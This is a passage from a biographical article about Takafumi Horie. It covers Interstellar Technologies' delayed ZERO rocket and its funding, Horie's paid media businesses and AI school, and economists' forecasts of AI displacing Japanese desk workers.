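The rocket has grown a lot. IST's engineers first had in mind a launcher for 100 kg, according to *Interstellar Technologies* on newspace.im, a database of launch companies. The database now lists a price of $5.2 million per launch, or about ¥810 million at 2026 exchange rates. That is at least eight times the tens of millions of yen Inagawa had hoped for. His price would have been between ¥100,000 and ¥1 million per kilogram for a 100 kg payload, and ZERO's target of about ¥810,000 is still within that range. But the owner of one small satellite would now have to share the ride or pay for unused capacity. Horie joked in 2017 that he would not mind the Super Cub turning into a kei car, the smallest class of Japanese car, if sponsors paid. Sponsors did pay, and the rocket has grown even more than his comparison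 suggested.

Toyota is the best-known investor in Interstellar Technologies (IST). In January 2025 it agreed to invest ¥7 billion through its subsidiary Woven by Toyota in return for a board seat, according to Fortune (2025). Woven's chief executive, Hajime Kumabe, took the seat that month, according to Interstellar Technologies (2025). A year later IST closed a ¥20.1 billion funding round, which brought its total funding to ¥44.6 billion, according to Interstellar Technologies (2026). About a quarter of the round was borrowed, according to *Japanese rocket startup Interstellar raises another $129.7 million in private investment capital*, a post on the space blog Behind the Black.

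The state has also backed ZERO through a programme that supports startups in stages and drops some at each review. Four rocket companies entered in 2023, and IST was one of two left in March 2026. IST can receive up to ¥15.4 billion in total, according to Interstellar Technologies (2026), and the last stage must include a flight.

The target date for that flight has slipped repeatedly, staying roughly two or three years away for most of a decade. Horie said in June 2017 that the satellite launcher would be operating by 2020. In January 2020 IST's slides gave 2022 or 2023. The company then aimed for 2025, according to *Japan's Interstellar Technologies aims to launch 1st orbital rocket in 2025*. In October 2024 its representatives told a conference that 2026 was the earliest possible year, according to the launch listing *Maiden Flight Mission*. By August 2025 the company expected to launch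 in 2027, Reim reported in *Interstellar Unveils Five Customers For First Zero Rocket Launch*.

The launch pad has also been late. The town of Taiki, which owns it, started construction in 2022 and once expected it to be ready in fiscal 2023. The town finished its share of the main works in October 2026, according to sorae's *北海道大樹町の新射場「LC1」、主要工事が完了 民間による管理・運営も開始* (2026), and expects the pad to be complete by March 2027. IST is still installing its own propellant equipment there. The company wants to launch soon after the pad is complete but has not set a date. Space Launch Now lists the launch for December 2027, with the date still to be determined. The rocket is due to carry seven private satellites.

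### Horie's case for a Japanese space industry

Horie has argued that rockets matter to Japan as well as to IST. According to a press release from Interstellar Technologies, he predicted in a 2020 book, whose title means "Why I Go to Space", that electric vehicles and a falling birth rate would shrink the car industry, and he proposed space as one replacement. He gave a fuller version of the argument in a talk in Fukuoka the next year, which Yamamoto (2022) wrote up for Dentsu in *Horie-mon declares*. He said that electric cars are simple to build, so the suppliers who make precise, light parts for today's cars will lose work, and that rocket makers need exactly those skills. Countries also want rockets built at home for security reasons.

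His other main point was Taiki's geography. Rockets usually fly east, to gain speed from the Earth's rotation, or south, to reach orbits over the poles, and Taiki has open sea in both directions. Horie was wrong to say that no other developed country had this advantage, since Rocket Lab launches east and south from a single site in New Zealand.

The argument about car suppliers has held up better. When IST passed its review in March 2026, the committee wrote that the alliance with Toyota "suggests the potential to turn rocket launching into a domestic industry". But Japan builds millions of cars a year, and it launched only three rockets in 2025, out of 316 worldwide. Even the government's goal of about 30 launches a year by the early 2030s would keep only a small fraction of those suppliers busy.

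Horie's answer to that is satellites. He said in Fukuoka that a smartphone needs little more than solar panels and a way to control its orientation to work as a satellite, and that entertainment would drive demand, as it had on the internet. According to the Milken Institute, he set up Our Stars in 2021 to offer satellite internet, low-altitude observation and a capsule to bring experiments back to Earth. Interstellar Technologies now describes Our Stars as one of its brands. The plan has since narrowed somewhat. Reim reports in *Japan's Interstellar Raises $130M, Partly To Boost Satellite R&D* that part of the money IST raised in January 2026 is for satellites that communicate directly with users' devices.

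### Pioneer or promoter

People who credit Horie with opening private spaceflight in Japan can point to MOMO-3 and to the judgment of outsiders with something to lose. Nine launch companies from Japan and abroad responded when the town of Taiki asked who might use its new launch pad, and sorae reported that the town rated IST's plan the most credible. Government reviewers and Toyota reached similar views. Sceptics had questioned whether Livedoor had much of a business behind its share price, but IST has built and flown rockets. Its engineers did that work, though it is hard to see who besides Horie would have paid a club of amateurs to carry on in 2005.

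Horie's own forecasts are the main evidence critics can use against him. Besides the 2020 date for a satellite launcher, he said in 2017 that it "wouldn't be surprising" if a factory in Taiki employed 5,000 people in about five years. IST had 152 employees in March 2024. His interviewer recalled an earlier goal of ten launches a day from Taiki within five years, but the company has launched seven MOMOs in all, none since July 2021. He planned to explore asteroids after the satellite launcher.

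Slow progress is normal in the rocket business, and launching sooner doesn't guarantee success. IST's rival Space One has launched three Kairos rockets, and none has reached orbit. The third flew for 69 seconds in March 2026 before its automatic safety system ended the flight, probably because static electricity had interrupted communications inside that system, according to sorae's *スペースワンが「カイロス」3号機の飛行中断について原因究明結果を報告* (2026). These difficulties excuse IST's engineers more than they do Horie, who compared IST to SpaceX in its early years when he made his forecast about jobs.

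IST has little room for another delay. The government programme funding much of ZERO ends in March 2028, three months after the first-flight date the tracker now lists.

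## Public commentator since 2013: YouTube, books and views on AI

Horie already had paying readers when he left prison in March 2013. He had kept up an online newsletter from his cell, while staff posted to Twitter for him. According to a TEDxSapporo speaker profile from that year, the newsletter had over 10,000 subscribers. At an illustrative price of ¥500 a month, 10,000 subscribers would pay ¥60 million a year, before the publishing platform took its share.

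His first new business was 7gogo, a joint venture with CyberAgent, a Japanese online advertising and blog company. According to Computerworld's *Japanese Internet icon, free from prison, starts app design firm*, 7gogo planned a celebrity group-chat app and aimed for a million users within a year of launch. Horie could advertise it to his nearly one million Twitter followers. The company also welcomed former Livedoor employees on its website. The choice of product was slightly ironic because NHN, which had bought Livedoor's web business, also owned Line, a chat app already popular in Japan.

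### A free audience and paid products

Horie's YouTube channel dates from 2009 and had about 1.9 million subscribers and 711 million views in 2026. Channels of that size usually earn advertising money, but selling higher-priced products to viewers can bring in more. Horie has offered his audience books, the newsletter and an online salon (a paid membership community), the Takafumi Horie Innovation University (HIU). The business site Toyo Keizai Online lists 96 articles under his name, on subjects from university entrance exams to spending money. His author profile there advertises the salon and two of his books.

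Horie's businesses also support each other. In 2018 his company SNS media&consulting and a partner, Hitomedia, announced Zero High School, which promised practical activity instead of classroom study. TechWave (2018) reported that students could help to build and launch rockets, produce and sell wagyu beef, or learn the sushi trade, with support from HIU's roughly 1,500 members. The school could therefore use the rocket company to attract students and the salon's paying members to help them.

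HIU has shrunk since then. iU (2025), a professional university in Tokyo, put the membership at nearly 500 in July 2025, and Toyo Keizai Online's profile puts it at over 500. These are round numbers from promotional biographies, but a fall of two-thirds is too large to be due to rounding. Even if every member subscribed to the YouTube channel, they would be only about one in 3,800 of its subscribers, so the channel's size is a poor guide to how many people will pay for Horie's advice.

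In May 2020 the politician Takashi Tachibana named a new party after Horie, the Horiemon New Party, and put Horie's likeness on its posters. Its policies included abolishing cash and rebuilding Edo Castle. Horie said he had no connection with the party, and he did not run as one of its candidates. Election officials in Tokyo received more than 300 inquiries about the posters, but the party won 0.72% of the vote for governor that summer. Because Horie had disowned the party, the result is weak evidence of his own popularity.

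Horie's relations with Fuji Television, which had fought off his 2005 bid for its parent radio company, had become friendlier by 2025. In July that year, iU announced that Horie and Fuji Television's president, Kenji Shimizu, would both speak to a class on the future of media, though this fell far short of the alliance Horie had wanted. Fuji was again under pressure from investors. In June, shareholders of its parent company had rejected all 12 board candidates proposed by the investment firm Dalton Investments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fuji Media Shareholders Spurn Activist-Backed Board Members* (2025).

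### AI in Horie's media

Horie's work now includes AI as a theme, though sometimes the connection is loose. In December 2025 he published a series on Toyo Keizai Online called "Why I Cook: 40 Perspectives for Living Freely in the AI Age". Its headlines were about making whisky in Hokkaido, convenience-store crisps and whether eating out is unhealthy.

On 15 February 2026, Horie interviewed Takuma Shito, head of the company LIFEFUND, on his YouTube channel about AI in the construction industry. According to PR Times' *Takafumi Horie Discusses Construction AI* (2026), Shito argued that veteran employees use AI better than young ones because somebody has to judge whether the AI's answer is right, and years of experience on building sites give them a standard to judge it by. The account comes from LIFEFUND's publicity, so it is weak evidence that veterans do better, but the reasoning is plausible.

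Those opinions are Shito's, not Horie's. Neither the press release nor the title of a cooking series shows which jobs Horie expects AI to replace, how he thinks companies should adopt it, which claims about it he considers hype, or whether he wants governments to regulate it.

Horie argues that rockets can provide new work for car-parts suppliers. His argument relies on a common reassurance about new technology, that people who lose work in one industry find it in another. This may not be true of AI.

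### Whether displaced workers will have somewhere to go

The economist Tomohiro Inoue describes the same pattern in *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方*, a set of slides on the website of Japan's communications ministry. Machines displaced farm workers, who moved into factories, and later displaced factory workers, who moved into services. Inoue, who teaches at Komazawa University and studied computer science before economics, expects the pattern to break because AI will already be doing the work in whatever industry people try to enter next.

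That prediction depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Inoue defines as AI that can do most of what an average worker can do on a computer. In a 2016 book he expected it around 2030, and the slides still give that date. In *なぜ AI 時代にディレクションワークが爆発的に増大するか？*, Inoue (2025) wrote that AGI in 2027 would not be surprising, but warned readers not to accept such forecasts uncritically. He expects AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to affect back-office work, customer support and sales before AGI arrives, and general-purpose robots to threaten manual jobs in the 2030s.

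Higher productivity can eliminate jobs even without AGI, depending on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose AI doubles what each worker produces and the price halves. A firm of 100 people still needs all 100 if customers buy twice as much, but it needs only 70 if they buy 40% more and 150 if they buy three times as much. So Inoue sees little difference between AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them, since both let fewer people produce the same output.

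The logic is sound, but it does not establish how large the losses will be. Inoue's main example from the Japanese labour market is a fall in mid-career hiring of middle-aged programmers, whose occupation AI affected early.

This could be true even if Shito is right that experienced workers benefit most. Veterans know their own company's sites and customers, but much of that knowledge loses its value when they apply for a job elsewhere. Japanese employment practices could widen the gap. In a March 2026 interview with the business video outlet PIVOT (2026), the engineer Satoshi Nakajima said that AI might replace about 80% of desk work within ten years, but that Japanese companies would respond mainly by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing staff. If so, companies could accurately report that their veterans were thriving while outsiders struggled to find work.

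Japan's shrinking workforce is a reason to expect less unemployment than Inoue does. Fortune reported in July 2026 that Cognition AI, which makes the AI software engineer Devin, had opened its first Asian office in Tokyo, attracted by Japan's old software and declining workforce. If the number of workers falls as fast as the number of jobs, unemployment need not rise. The decline in workers could offset a modest loss of jobs, but not the replacement of 80% of desk work in a decade.

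The savings may also take time to appear. Hisamatsu (2026), in *「AI導入したのに、仕事が楽にならないんだが？」の正体*, discussed complaints from people whose work had not become easier after their companies adopted AI. These complaints are evidence against quick gains from today's tools more than against Inoue's forecast, which is about AI that can do nearly all of a desk worker's job.

Inoue expects three kinds of work to last: creative work, management, and hospitality, in which he includes nursing care. By 2050 only a small minority would do them, and the state would pay everyone a basic income of, for example, ¥70,000 a month. He also argues that the common fear of AI destroying humanity contradicts the common fear of it taking every job, because if AI might run out of control, people will have to keep making the important decisions. That is a reason for people to keep those jobs, but a company under pressure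 to cut costs might hand the decisions to AI anyway.

### Influence and interests

Inoue advises workers to get better at what he calls direction, which means deciding what to make, instructing the AI and checking the result. But he doubts that more than a handful of people could make a living from it. He argues that generative AI raises the output of unskilled people most, so skill may lose its market value.

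That is awkward for anyone selling AI training, including the Horiemon AI school, whose courses cover image generation, running social media accounts and writing with ChatGPT. Weblio surveyed 12 of its students in September 2025. Nine had paid between ¥100,000 and ¥200,000, and nine gave trust in a school created by Horie as a reason for enrolling, which suggests that his name helps to sell the courses. The sample is too small to judge the quality of the teaching, and one student seems to have padded an answer with a single repeated character. The survey also leaves Horie's role unclear, since some students described him as supervising the school and others only as involved in it.

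Horie's best qualification as a commentator is that he has often taken up new technology early and tried to make money from it. He was building websites in 1995 and had a YouTube channel by 2009. He also speaks plainly, so readers know what he is recommending even if they may disagree. His advice in the headline of an October 2026 article is not to look at the price tag, and to spend money on the things you use every day. An academic like Inoue, with over a hundred slides of definitions and diagrams, is unlikely to reach as many people.

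Horie's plain speaking can turn into provocation. In 2018 he said that veganism was bad for people's health and promised on Twitter to "crush" vegans. An associate professor at Bunkyo University replied that the health claim had no basis in nutrition science, which is outside Horie's field. Horie also had a commercial interest in the subject, because he promotes wagyu beef.

His position on AI is similar in some ways. He studied humanities and made his career in business, not in AI research. If he earns money from the school, he benefits when people believe they urgently need AI skills, though they may well need them. Someone who has run companies can give useful advice on adopting new tools, but forecasting when AI will replace particular jobs is a different skill, and Horie's predictions about his own rockets were years too early.
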